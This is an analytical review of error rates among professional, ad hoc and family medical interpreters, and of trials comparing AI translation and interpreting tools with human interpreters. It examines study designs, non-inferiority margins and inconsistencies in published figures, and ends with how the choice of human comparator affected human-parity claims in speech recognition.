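| Any error, by video | −1.05 (−1.26 to −0.84) | 0.35 (0.28 to 0.43) |
| Consequential error, in person | −0.06 (−1.05 to 0.92) | 0.94 (0.35 to 2.51) |

The professionals' advantage is large and clear for errors of any kind. For consequential errors, the interval for their odds runs from about a third to two and a half times those of the ad hoc interpreters, and no difference falls well within that range. The text nevertheless calls the professionals' odds "significantly lower", and the abstract presents the result as if it were as firm as the others.

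This result is less damaging to professionals than it may look. Like the shares, the model probably measures how likely an error is to be serious once an interpreter has made one. The ad hoc interpreters' errors may have been no worse on average, but there were more than twice as many of them per hundred utterances, and a patient is exposed to all of them.

### Where raters draw the line

The internists rated each error from 1 (clinically insignificant) to 4 (highly significant), and the mean was 1.67. Only 7.1% of errors scored 3 or 4, so for the mean to be that high, about half of all errors must have scored 2, "mildly clinically significant". Counting those as consequential too would raise the share of consequential errors from 7% to between 53% and 60%.

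That is about the range Flores and colleagues reported for hospital interpreters in 2003. The two studies may therefore differ much more in how serious an error had to be to count than in how dangerous the interpreters' errors were. A developer who counts only the more serious errors for an AI, but includes milder ones for people, could make almost any system look safe.

### Unspoken and mistaken words

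The ad hoc interpreters in the California recordings erred mostly by not passing on what was said. They omitted something in 33% of utterances, compared with 16% for both groups of professionals. In another 16%, they answered a question themselves instead of putting it to the patient or clinician, which professionals did in 1%. Without these answers, the gap in error rates between ad hoc interpreters and in-person professionals would shrink from 29 percentage points to 15.

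When the ad hoc interpreters did interpret, they chose wrong words about as often as professionals. Excluding utterances that an interpreter omitted or answered, substitutions and false fluency affected 7.0% of utterances for ad hoc interpreters, 7.7% for professionals in person and 6.1% for professionals by video. Substitutions matter most for safety, since the internists rated 13% of them as consequential, compared with 6% of omissions.

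In this clinic, the professionals' advantage came mainly from interpreting everything, as they are trained to do, and much less from a better vocabulary. Vocabulary may matter more where the terms are harder. PSNet's *Reducing clinical errors in cancer education* (2011) summarises a study by Gany and colleagues in an outpatient cancer clinic, where untrained interpreters were significantly more likely to make errors with medical terms.

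Clinicians and patients didn't notice the difference. After each visit, clinicians rated the quality of interpreting from 1 to 5, giving ad hoc interpreters 3.5, professionals by video 3.4 and professionals in person 3.1. Patients gave both ad hoc interpreters and in-person professionals 3.4, and video professionals 4.3. The internists who later read the transcripts rated overall quality at 1.8 for ad hoc interpreters, 2.8 for in-person professionals and 3.2 for video professionals. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't detect an omission, because the conversation continues smoothly without it. A clinic therefore can't substitute satisfaction scores for a measured error rate, whether the interpreter is a family member or an app.

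### Cancer consultations

Butow and colleagues found a smaller gap between professionals and relatives in an Australian study published in 2011. They recorded the first two consultations of immigrants who spoke Arabic, Cantonese, Mandarin or Greek and had just learned that they had incurable cancer. Ten oncologists in nine hospitals took part. Thirty-two patients had an interpreter, at 49 consultations. The published percentages imply that 21 of these consultations had a family interpreter, 17 a professional, 9 both, and 2 a health worker.

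Coders compared each rendering with the original speech. Professionals gave an equivalent version 65% of the time and relatives 50%, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Relatives therefore changed or dropped something 1.4 times as often as professionals. In the California primary care recordings, the ad hoc interpreters' error rate was more than twice the professionals'.

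The coders judged 70% of the changes inconsequential or positive. About 10% could have caused a misunderstanding, 5% made the speaker sound more authoritarian and 3% made a statement sound more certain than it was. If 30% of the changes by each kind of interpreter were potentially harmful, professionals made about 10 such changes per 100 passages and relatives about 15.

Butow's team concluded that family interpreters, and professionals by telephone, may still have a role, partly because most of the changes interpreters made were harmless. The team also reports no significant difference in equivalence between types of interpreter. This contradicts the 65% and 50% figures unless it refers to the consequences of the changes or to some other comparison. With 17 professional and 21 family consultations, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in harm. It therefore supports using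 a relative as a fallback more than it supports treating relatives and professionals as equals.

Butow presented this research at a conference in 2017. JONS's *Lost in Translation* (2017), a report in a journal for cancer nurses and patient navigators, treats two baselines as one. It says that interpreters rendered about 60% of speech fully and correctly, but also that they failed to interpret, or changed, 50% of what doctors said and 59% of what patients said. These figures can't all describe the same speech. The second pair comes from a later analysis that covered only talk about the prognosis, which was evidently interpreted less accurately than the rest of the conversation.

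In *Grappling with cultural differences* (2011), which covers the same group of patients, oncologists spoke an average of 1,443 words to immigrants with interpreters and 2,246 to patients born in Australia. Interpreters failed to pass on 20% of the patients' cues (hints that they wanted information or support). An error rate doesn't count the roughly 800 fewer words that doctors spoke, so an interpreter who slows the conversation can have a low error rate while the patient learns less.

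### Changes that relatives make on purpose

JONS reports that some relatives asked the interpreter not to pass on the true prognosis, arguing that the patient didn't need to know and that it would only frighten her. In one consultation, an oncologist who said he wanted the patient to know her diagnosis told her she had stage IIIA lung cancer, which is advanced, but the interpreter said the cancer was at an "initial stage". According to Butow, patients often realised that people were keeping something from them, and said they wanted the truth.

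Better vocabulary would not prevent such a change, because the person who makes it usually understands the original. Whether it counts as an error depends on whose wishes the interpreter serves. Relatives may see themselves as protecting the patient, but the doctor believes that the patient has heard the prognosis, and the patient may agree to treatment with a mistaken understanding of it. For a baseline on clinical accuracy, it makes sense to count these changes as errors but mark them as deliberate where the recording makes that clear.

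Professional interpreters may also deliberately change what is said when a family asks them to, so a hospital's professional baseline can include such changes. But relatives have more occasion to make them and no code of ethics that forbids it. *What is needed in culturally competent healthcare systems* reports that professional interpreters at an Australian health service said patients' children sometimes withhold information, and one said the children "interpret half the truth".

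Other changes come from relatives and friends joining the conversation. *Interpreter-mediated diabetes consultations* describes a visit in which the doctor was explaining that he would send the patient back for diabetes education. Instead of interpreting this, her son asked her what diabetes was, and then asked the doctor. In the 2012 emergency study, a family friend told the doctor that a child took no medicines and had no drug allergies. American Medical Network reports that the friend had never asked the mother.

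Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, studied family interpreting in Tehran. Two Azeri-speaking physicians listened to recordings of the 20 emergency interviews in which relatives interpreted for a Persian-speaking doctor. The first reviewer counted 61 errors: 41 additions, 14 omissions and 6 mistranslations. Fifty of the 61 occurred when the relative was telling the doctor what the patient had said.

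Additions were most common among relatives who lived with the patient. All 15 of them added something to the patient's words, compared with 30% of the 5 who lived elsewhere. They presumably knew about the illness already and filled in what the patient had left out. Some of this could help a doctor, but the doctor can't tell the patient's account from the relative's. A comparison with AI that covers only speech from doctor to patient would miss most of the errors these relatives made.

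The first reviewer marked 22 of the 61 errors as clinically significant, and the second marked 23 of 66. Both proportions are about 35%, although the figure in the paper's discussion is approximately 50%.

These relatives made about 3 errors per interview, while the California ad hoc interpreters averaged 64 per visit. The relatives were probably not 20 times as accurate. Labaf and colleagues had reviewers listen for errors without writing down the words, while the California coders went through transcripts utterance by utterance, a method that finds many more small omissions. The Tehran researchers had also told the relatives to translate everything and add nothing. Few families receive that instruction in an ordinary visit, so a baseline collected this way probably understates their usual error rate.

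When a relative interprets, a patient may decide not to mention some things, and no error count includes what the patient leaves out because it never shows up in a recording. Flores points out that an adult may avoid mentioning domestic abuse, drug use or depression when a child is interpreting. A professional can have a similar effect. Matthew Wynia, an HIV specialist interviewed for the same trade article, had a patient who refused any interpreter in the room but accepted one by phone, because that interpreter wouldn't know her.

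### Police interviews

Researchers on police interviews have also compared trained interpreters with untrained bilinguals, with conflicting results. Ewens, Vrij and colleagues ran studies in several languages and countries, including Britain, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and concluded that untrained bilinguals did as well as interpreters. Other researchers found that interpreters did significantly better, particularly in Australia, where interpreters are highly trained. One likely explanation is that the studies used "interpreter" for people with very different qualifications, in which case both findings could be accurate.

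Goodman-Delahunty (2019), in *Interpreting in interrogations and in court*, notes that most research on interpreted interviews looks at content and neglects rapport and turn-taking. She also cites evidence that an interpreter's choice of words can change how guilty a suspect seems. Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk (2020), in *Interactional management in a simulated police interview*, therefore tested how people handle the conversation itself. 100 trained interpreters and untrained English-Spanish bilinguals interpreted the same simulated interview with professional actors in Sydney.

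In a simulation, everyone interprets the same interview, so professionals don't get harder conversations than the others, as they may in a clinic. But an actor has no relatives in the room who want to hide the truth, so a simulation measures skill better than it measures what family interpreters actually do.

### The measured rates together

The table below gives the figures for each comparator. "About" marks a rate that depends on an estimate, such as a median multiplied by a share. The newest figures for professionals come from Feinberg and colleagues, who in 2026 tested interpreters who had taken four-week courses.

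| Comparator | Setting and study | Visits | Unit | Errors per 100 units | Consequential errors per 100 units | Consequential errors per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, at least 100 hours' training | Children's emergency care, Flores 2012 | about 4 | Visit | – | – | about 0.2 |
| Professional, under 100 hours | Children's emergency care, Flores 2012 | about 16 | Visit | – | – | about 4 |
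| Professional, in person, 40-hour course | Primary care, Nápoles and colleagues | 5 | Utterance | 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Professional, by video, 40-hour course | Primary care, Nápoles and colleagues | 22 | Utterance | 23 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Professional, 40-hour course and five years' service | Primary care, Jackson and colleagues | 38 | Utterance | 31 | 5 | about 6 |
| Professional, four-week course | Doctors' recorded speech, Feinberg and colleagues | – | Segment of about 78 words | – | 4.8 | – |
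| Professional | Cancer consultations, Butow 2011 | 17 | Passage | 35 | about 10 | – |
| Professional, state-certified | Intensive-care conferences, Pham and colleagues | 10 | Passage | 55 | about 43 | about 25 |
| Hospital interpreter, little or no training | Children's clinic, Flores 2003 | 6 | Visit | – | – | 20.5 |
| Ad hoc | Children's clinic, Flores 2003 | 7 | Visit | – | – | 18.1 |
| Ad hoc | Children's emergency care, Flores 2012 | 27 | Visit | – | – | about 7 |
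| Ad hoc, mostly adult children | Primary care, Nápoles and colleagues | 5 | Utterance | 54 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Family | Cancer consultations, Butow 2011 | 21 | Passage | 50 | about 15 | – |
| Family | Emergency interviews, Labaf and colleagues | 20 | Interview | – | – | about 1 |

Professionals' rates range from 0.8 to 43 consequential errors per 100 units, and from about 0.2 to about 25 per visit. Much of that range comes from differences in units, thresholds and settings, but some of it remains within a single study, where the same judges applied the same rules. In the 2012 emergency study, less-trained professionals made about 16 times as many consequential errors per visit as well-trained ones, while ad hoc interpreters made less than twice as many as professionals overall. The 16-fold ratio depends on those four or so visits and is probably too high. But even if it were 3, professionals'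 training would matter more than whether the interpreter is a professional.

*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes two studies in which remote interpreters who spoke almost simultaneously with the doctor or patient made fewer errors than those who waited for a pause. The review attributes this to their having less to remember. It found no consensus on whether interpreting in person, by video or by phone is the most accurate.

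"Professional interpreter" is therefore too vague to serve as the human baseline for a claim about AI. Suppose an AI interpreter makes 3 consequential errors per 100 utterances in routine primary care. Its vendor could cite the 5 that Jackson and colleagues found and say that the AI beats experienced professionals. A critic could cite the 0.8 or the 1.7 from California and say that it makes about two to four times as many errors as people with a 40-hour course. Both would be comparing figures from judges who followed different rules. A clinic could settle the question by having its own interpreters and the AI interpret the same conversations, with the same judges scoring both.

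## Studies that compare AI interpreters with human interpreters

In a trial, the AI and the human interpreters interpret the same speech and the same judges score both, so neither side has harder conversations. Researchers have run several such trials since 2021, and nearly all compared the AI with professional interpreters.

### How a trial works

Researchers can test AI and human interpreters on recordings of real visits, in which doctors hesitate and restart their sentences, or on scripts, which are easier to control and usually easier to interpret. Lee, Khoong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Commercially Available Machine Interpretation Applications for Simple Clinical Communication*, wrote 105 short phrases for clinicians and 105 for patients, of the kind they exchange around the time of an operation. They played the same recordings of these phrases to three phone apps and to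 professional interpreters.

Judges can score the results in two ways. In direct rating, bilingual judges listen to each rendering and score it. They can hear whether it sounds natural, but a study in six languages needs six sets of judges. In back-translation, another translator puts each rendering back into English, and English speakers compare it with the original. One clinician can then judge every language, but the back-translator may add mistakes or correct clumsy wording without noting it.

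Judges shouldn't know which renderings came from the AI, because they may be stricter or more lenient with a machine. Hiding the source is difficult with speech, since most people recognise a synthetic voice. Researchers could have one person read both sets of renderings aloud, but then nobody could judge the AI's pronunciation and pacing.

Researchers also have to decide how close the AI must come to human performance. An ordinary statistical test is designed to detect a difference, and a small study may find none because it has too little data. A vendor could present that result as proof that its AI is as good as a human interpreter. In a non-inferiority test, researchers instead set a non-inferiority margin before anyone scores a rendering. This margin is the largest shortfall against the human comparator that they will tolerate, and the AI passes only if the data rule out a shortfall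 that large.

Lee and colleagues allowed an app's share of acceptable renderings to fall up to 15 percentage points below that of professional interpreters. They called a rendering acceptable if it scored at least 16 out of 20 for accuracy, fluency, meaning and clinical risk combined. Every rendering by the professional interpreters was acceptable. From English to Spanish, the best app was Google Translate, with 84% of its renderings acceptable (95% interval 77% to 91%). Its shortfall could therefore be anything from 9 to 23 points, and the app failed because that range extends past 15.

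The apps did far worse with what patients said. Only 36% to 41% of those translations were acceptable, and one app turned a patient's question about blood transfusions into "During the operation, I was not mathematically". The scores are out of date because they are for the apps as they were in February 2021, but the gap between the two directions of translation is a good reason to test both.

### A non-inferiority test with numbers

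Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, compared the app LingualAI with two certified medical interpreters. The app transcribes speech, translates it and reads the translation aloud. UTHealth Houston developed it, and the researchers who tested it work there too. The source speech was 33 English and Spanish lines from three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, and the margin was 0.30 points.

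For the accuracy of medical terms, the test goes like this:

1. Subtract the app's score from the interpreters' score in each of 38 pairs of ratings, and take the average. The app's mean shortfall is 0.071 points.
2. Work out the standard error, which measures how far that average would typically move if someone repeated the trial. The published figures imply 0.0634.
3. Find the largest shortfall that the data reasonably allow. With 38 pairs, a one-sided 95% bound is the mean plus 1.687 standard errors, or 0.071 + 1.687 × 0.0634 = 0.178.
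4. Compare this upper bound with the margin. Since 0.178 is less than 0.30, the app is non-inferior on terminology.

The table gives the results for eight of the 12 qualities, and shows what would happen with a margin of 0.20.

| Quality | Mean shortfall | Upper bound | Margin of 0.30 | Margin of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Pass | Pass |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Pass | Fail |
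| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Pass | Fail |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | Fail | Fail |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | Fail | Fail |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | Fail | Fail |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | Fail | Fail |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | Fail | Fail |

With the stricter margin, the results no longer support the claim that the app conveys meaning as well as the interpreters do. Singh and colleagues tried a margin of 0.20 themselves on the first two scenarios, and again only terminology passed. With a margin of 0.35, five of the 12 qualities would have passed instead of three. The margin has to be fixed in advance because a developer who has already seen the upper bounds can choose a margin that gives the number of passes they want.

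Vocabulary fails at the margin of 0.30 even though its mean shortfall is only 0.18, because the data are also consistent with a shortfall of 0.32. A failure like this doesn't show that the app's vocabulary is worse by more than the margin, and a larger trial might have found that it passes. The fluency failure does show a shortfall greater than the margin, since even the smallest shortfall reasonably consistent with the data, about 0.78, is well above 0.30.

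Researchers also need to decide in advance which results count most. Singh and colleagues list clarity as a primary quality in their results but as a voice-related quality in their methods. The app passed on the other two primary qualities, terminology and meaning, so it passed two of three primary tests under the first classification and both under the second.

### What a margin allows

Singh and colleagues give three reasons for choosing a margin of 0.30. A common rule of thumb treats half a standard deviation as the smallest difference that matters, which for ratings like these is between 0.25 and 0.35. Earlier studies had used similar margins. Bilingual clinician-evaluators also agreed that a drop of 0.30 would begin to affect a clinician's confidence without changing the literal meaning.

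That last reason assumes that the shortfall consists of small differences on many lines. An average can also drop by 0.30 if 7.5% of lines fall from a perfect 5 to a 1 and the rest match the interpreters, since 0.075 × 4 = 0.30. The primary care visits that Jackson and colleagues recorded had about 113 utterances each, so 7.5% would be about eight utterances per visit rated 1. LingualAI probably didn't fail this way, because Singh and colleagues found that most of its remaining problems were in delivery, such as a monotone voice or a misplaced pause, but a system that did could still have passed the test. A trial that reports average ratings should therefore also count consequential errors and set a separate margin for them.

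The scripts may have been too easy to show a difference between the app and the interpreters on meaning. The interpreters averaged between 4.81 and 4.89 out of 5 on every quality, and judges gave the app and the interpreters the same terminology score in 66% of comparisons. If almost any competent rendering of a line earns a 5, the app and the interpreters will score about the same on that line, even if they differ widely on harder ones.

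The judges' agreement was only 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was higher for terminology (0.41) and lower for clarity (0.25). The high scores partly explain the low alpha, since judges who nearly always give a 5 will mostly agree by chance. Low agreement doesn't necessarily help the AI, because random differences between judges widen the interval and make the test harder to pass, though judges who give everything a 5 make it easier.

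A more serious problem is that the 38 pairs came from at most nine people. Eight clinicians rated the first scenario, seven the second and four the third, which makes 19 sets of ratings, each split into clinicians' lines and patients' lines. A clinician who rated all three scenarios would therefore count six times. Nobody could correct for this because the ratings were anonymous, so the true upper bounds are probably higher than the published ones. Terminology, at 0.30, has room for a higher bound, but meaning has less.

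Singh and colleagues also measured speed and cost. LingualAI took 9.7 seconds per message, which they consider short enough for a smooth conversation. That seems optimistic, because 113 utterances would involve about 18 minutes of waiting, longer than the average visit that Jackson and colleagues recorded. Human interpreters who wait for a pause also take time, though. A 10-minute conversation cost three or four cents with the app, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video.

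### Google Translate's voice mode in six languages

Feinberg and colleagues, who used real doctors' speech and back-translation, found a much larger gap than the LingualAI trial did. The table shows, by language, the segments that the clinician marked as clinically wrong. In one of these segments, a doctor told a patient to do something every morning "even if you don't have a headache", and the back-translation was "If you don't have a headache every morning".

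| Clinically wrong segments | App | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Vietnamese | 4 of 28 (14.3%) | 1 of 28 (3.6%) |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 (28.6%) | 3 of 14 (21.4%) |
| Arabic, Burmese and Swahili | 20 of 42 (47.6%) | 0 of 42 |
| All six languages | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The app's rate in the four less common languages combined was 42.9%. Most of the gap between the app and the interpreters comes from Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. In Spanish and Vietnamese, the gap is three segments, which chance could easily produce.

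The Amharic row shows how much a human baseline can depend on one person. Each language seems to have had one interpreter, and the Amharic interpreter made three of the interpreters' four clinically significant errors. Without Amharic, their rate of such errors falls from 4.8% to 1.4%. The interpreter would have served an Amharic-speaking patient in this trial about as badly as the app would have. Feinberg and colleagues rightly warn against applying the result to Amharic interpreters in general.

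The published test statistics don't match. Feinberg and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at segments that one side got wrong and the other got right. If the app alone was wrong on *b* segments and the interpreters alone on *c*, the statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

For clinical errors, b − c must be 28 − 4 = 24. The statistic is largest when c is 0, which gives 24² ÷ 24 = 24.00. The body of the paper reports exactly this figure, so the app must also have failed on every segment that an interpreter got wrong. The abstract gives 45.07, which these counts can't produce. For linguistic errors, the abstract gives 19.78, but the largest possible value is 11. The body gives 7.12, which fits if the app alone was wrong on 14 segments and the interpreters alone on 3. The figures in the body are the ones to use, and they still show a clear difference overall, though the evidence on linguistic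 errors is weaker than the abstract suggests.

Blinding the clinician didn't fix one weakness in the design. Two researchers first compared the back-translations with the original English, one checking the app and the other the interpreters. The clinician then reviewed only the segments they had marked as wrong. If the researcher checking the interpreters was more lenient, the clinician never saw some of the interpreters' errors. But this would explain the whole gap only if that researcher had missed 24 clinically wrong segments out of 84, which is hard to believe.

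As a check, both researchers coded the same 20 segments. Feinberg and colleagues report four disagreements and a kappa of 0.85. Ordinary kappa cannot exceed the raw agreement, which was 80% here, so they may have used a weighted version that gives partial credit when one judge chooses "partially wrong" and the other "totally wrong".

The table of errors also lists more clinically wrong segments (8) than linguistically wrong ones (4) for the app in Burmese. The clinician saw only linguistically wrong segments, so the clinical count should not be higher. The linguistic column probably omits some errors, so the clinical figures are safer to quote.

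Having an investigator read the doctors' words to the app probably helped it, if anything, by removing any noise and mumbling in the original recordings. But someone reading out every "ah" and half-finished sentence may not sound much like natural speech. Playing the original recordings to the app, as Lee and colleagues did, would have avoided this uncertainty.

The length of the segments matters more for anyone who wants to reuse the 33.3%. At 78.5 words on average, and up to 140, they were far longer than the 20 words that Sinow and colleagues recommend as a limit, and a single bad mistake was enough to make a whole segment wrong. If mistakes fall evenly through the speech, the app's error rate for 20-word stretches would be

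1 − (1 − 0.333)^(20 ÷ 78.5) = 0.098

or about 10%. The same calculation gives about 1% for the interpreters. The app still does much worse, but a clinic whose doctors speak in short sentences shouldn't expect it to get every third one wrong.

### Written discharge instructions

Trials of written translation are easier to run than trials of interpreting, and some have larger samples. They don't test listening, memory or speaking, so their results can't replace those from interpreting trials, but they show how the margin and the quality of the human comparator affect the outcome.

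Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, divided 34 sets of instructions from a Seattle children's hospital into 148 sections. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and a commercial translation service each translated the sections into four languages. The same professional translator scored both versions of a section without being told which was which. The scores of the two versions differed by 0.2 points on a 5-point scale.

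In Spanish, the AI passed on completeness and accuracy (which the study calls adequacy) and on the severity of its errors, but it failed on fluency. It also failed on meaning, where its mean shortfall was 0.08 and the upper bound of the interval was 0.20, equal to the margin. With the LingualAI trial's margin of 0.30, it would have passed on meaning. Martos and colleagues describe the AI as "inferior in meaning", a stronger claim than the data support, because the interval includes zero difference.

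The two trials also calculated their upper bounds differently. Martos and colleagues used a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is stricter than the one-sided bound in the LingualAI trial. With the one-sided method, their upper bound for Spanish meaning would be about 0.18, and the AI would have passed even with a margin of 0.20. With the two-sided method, LingualAI's upper bound for terminology would rise from 0.178 to just under 0.200. Readers who compare "non-inferior" results therefore need to know both the margin each trial used and how it calculated its bound.

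The professionals made plenty of consequential errors themselves:

| Language | Sections with a consequential error, AI | Sections with a consequential error, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Professionals made at least one consequential error in 20 of the 34 complete sets of instructions in Chinese. For Spanish, the comparison also depends on whether faulty sections or faulty sets are counted. The AI and the professionals each had ten faulty sections, but the AI's were spread over eight sets of instructions and the professionals' over four. Twice as many families would therefore have received a faulty set from the AI, although with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

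A weak human comparator makes it easier for an AI to look good. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) reports how linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations of 20 texts into six languages. In Bengali, ChatGPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 5 for overall quality and the professional linguists scored 3.5, so the AI matched the professionals, but neither score is high. In Armenian, the professionals scored about the same, 3.6, but the AI scored only 2.4. A hospital that wants good Bengali instructions needs to set a minimum score as well as compare the AI with professionals.

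Brewster and colleagues also tested a third option, in which a professional linguist corrected the AI's draft. Across the six languages, raters preferred the corrected drafts 46.5% of the time and purely professional translations 28.4%. Corrected drafts took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translations from scratch. US rules require a qualified person to review machine translation wherever accuracy is essential, so a corrected draft is closer than raw AI output to what a hospital could lawfully use.

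Somali was an exception. The AI's drafts were poor, but the linguists spent only 3.9 minutes correcting each one, and the corrected drafts scored below professional translations for fluency and for preserving information. The Armenian drafts were also poor, but the linguists working on them spent 11.2 minutes on each, and the corrected drafts were better than the professional translations. The Somali linguists may have trusted the AI's drafts too much, although other differences between the languages could also explain the gap.

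Older studies often had no human translators to compare with. Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, found potentially harmful errors in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones. These rates are hard to judge because nobody had measured how often human translators would make such errors on the same texts.

### AI systems compared with each other

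Some recent studies of spoken medical language also have no human translations to compare with the AI's. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 heart and lung consultations in Taiwan and had three AI systems translate them into Japanese. Eight professional interpreters rated the translations of 40 utterances for accuracy, from 0 to 5. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had a median score of 5. Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning app that relies mainly on Google's translation, each had a median of 2.

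The interpreters in this study only judged the translations. Their ratings show which system they thought best, but a median of 5 doesn't show that ChatGPT matches an interpreter. Showing that would have required interpreters to translate the same utterances live.

The study probably also exaggerates the gap between the systems. An investigator picked the 40 utterances from 2,450 and left out any that all three systems had translated identically, which would tend to remove the easy ones. ChatGPT also received instructions about the setting and the speakers. The text reports that lay readers were most satisfied with ChatGPT, but the results table shows the highest satisfaction scores for UD Talk, probably because its columns are in the wrong order.

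Google Translate and ChatGPT made different kinds of errors. When a relative mentioned a patient's kidney values, Google Translate's output referred to a kidney and an index finger, while ChatGPT interpreted the phrase correctly from its context. Feinberg and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about Google Translate's voice mode and doesn't establish how well a large language model would interpret the same recordings.

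Vendors can choose comparators that suit them. Boostlingo, which sells interpreting services, announced in *New Study Helps Define How AI Interpreting Should Be Measured* (2026) that its two AI systems had beaten an open-source model and a commercial rival on medical audio. The company used expert human translations as the answer key and scored each system with automatic measures of translation quality. This method treats the human translations as correct by definition, so it can show which system comes closest to them but not whether AI makes more or fewer errors than a human interpreter.

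### What patients prefer and what they understand

Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) summarises a study in which 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated follow-up visits, one with an AI interpreter and one with a human interpreter by video. They liked the AI for routine matters because it was quick and private, but preferred a person for emotional or high-stakes conversations. Some doubted that the AI could handle dialects.

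The study measured preferences and didn't count errors. Patients in the California recordings rated untrained interpreters as highly as trained ones in the room, so a preference for an AI isn't evidence that it is accurate. In the trade article *NEJM Catalyst Study Validates No Barrier's Hybrid AI-Human Model for High-Stakes Surgical*, Pennic (2026) nevertheless presented the study as validating the product of the company that supplied the AI. The human interpreters also came from a single service, which Abramovitch (2026), a co-founder of the AI supplier, identifies as the video interpreting firm Jeenie.

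It is better to ask patients what they now plan to do. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal by Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford that AI translation should have to pass a non-inferiority test on patients' comprehension. Patients who read the AI translation of their instructions would have to identify the safe thing to do as often as those who read a certified human translation. This would catch translations that are accurate but too difficult for the reader, as well as errors that judges consider minor but that mislead patients.

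The drawback is the number of patients it takes. Suppose 80% of patients understand their instructions whichever version they get, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 95% bound. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 6.2 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ margin²

A trial with a margin of 10 percentage points needs about 200 patients per group, and one with a margin of 5 points needs about 800. Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed, which helps explain why researchers settle for a few judges and a rating scale.

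### Which people the AI has faced

| Study | AI | Human side | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Three phone apps, February 2021 | Professional interpreters | 210 short recorded phrases |
| Singh and colleagues | LingualAI | Two certified interpreters | 33 scripted lines |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Google Translate voice mode, early 2026 | Apparently one interpreter per language, with a four-week course | 14 segments of doctors' speech |
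| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator | A commercial translation service | 148 written sections |
| Brewster and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, November 2024 version | Professional linguists, with and without an AI draft | 20 written texts |
| Mass General Brigham | No Barrier | Video interpreters | Simulated visits, patients' preferences only |
| Chao and colleagues | ChatGPT, Google Translate and UD Talk | None (interpreters as judges) | 40 utterances from real visits |
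| Boostlingo | Its own two systems and two rivals | None (human translations as the answer key) | Real and staged medical audio |

None of these studies tested enough interpreters in any one language to show how much interpreters vary. When a trial includes only one or two, we can't tell whether they were average or unusually good or bad. No trial of the models of late 2026 appears to have been published either. ChatGPT-4o was about two years old by then, so its results probably understate what a current model could do.

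No published trial appears to have compared an AI interpreter with ad hoc or family interpreters on the same material. The closest substitute is to compare each with professional interpreters. In the trial by Feinberg and colleagues, the app produced clinically wrong segments seven times as often as professionals. In the California recordings, ad hoc interpreters made consequential errors about three times as often as professionals on video and six times as often as professionals in the room. In the Australian cancer consultations, relatives made potentially harmful changes about one and a half times as often as professionals.

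These ratios suggest that the app does worse than untrained people, but they rest on four errors by the interpreters in one trial and four by the in-person professionals in another, and the professionals had different training. The ratios also leave out the most typical fault of untrained interpreters, who often answered for the patient. An app that only translates doesn't do this, and a test limited to doctors' speech gives interpreters little chance to do it.

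Researchers could compare AI directly with relatives who interpret, without asking any family to take part in an experiment with AI. They could record visits at which a relative was already going to interpret, play the doctor's and the patient's original words to an AI afterwards, and have the same judges score both interpretations. The relative would already have shaped the conversation the AI hears, and some questions might never have reached the patient, so judges would have to record those questions separately.

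## How the choice of people has changed claims of human-level AI

In other fields too, claims that AI has reached human level have depended on which people researchers tested and how. In speech recognition, testing a different group of transcribers put one such claim in doubt within five months.

### Transcribing telephone calls

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, compared a Microsoft system with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. They measured the word error rate:

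word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference transcript

On the Switchboard recordings, in which strangers discuss a set topic, the transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% and the system 5.8%. The test has about 21,400 words, so the system made roughly 20 fewer errors. On the CallHome recordings, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, the transcribers' rate was 11.3% and the system's 11.0%.

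Microsoft was already sending recordings to a commercial vendor every week. One person there transcribed them and a second corrected the transcript. One week, the researchers added the test recordings to the batch without comment, so the transcribers handled them as ordinary work.

In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues thought a human error rate of 5.9% was high. Researchers had long cited 4%, although Xiong and colleagues could trace that figure only to a "personal communication". Saon's team at IBM chose three transcribers and a senior checker for the quality of their past work. The transcribers listened to the recordings three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio.

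| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, corrected | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after correction | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
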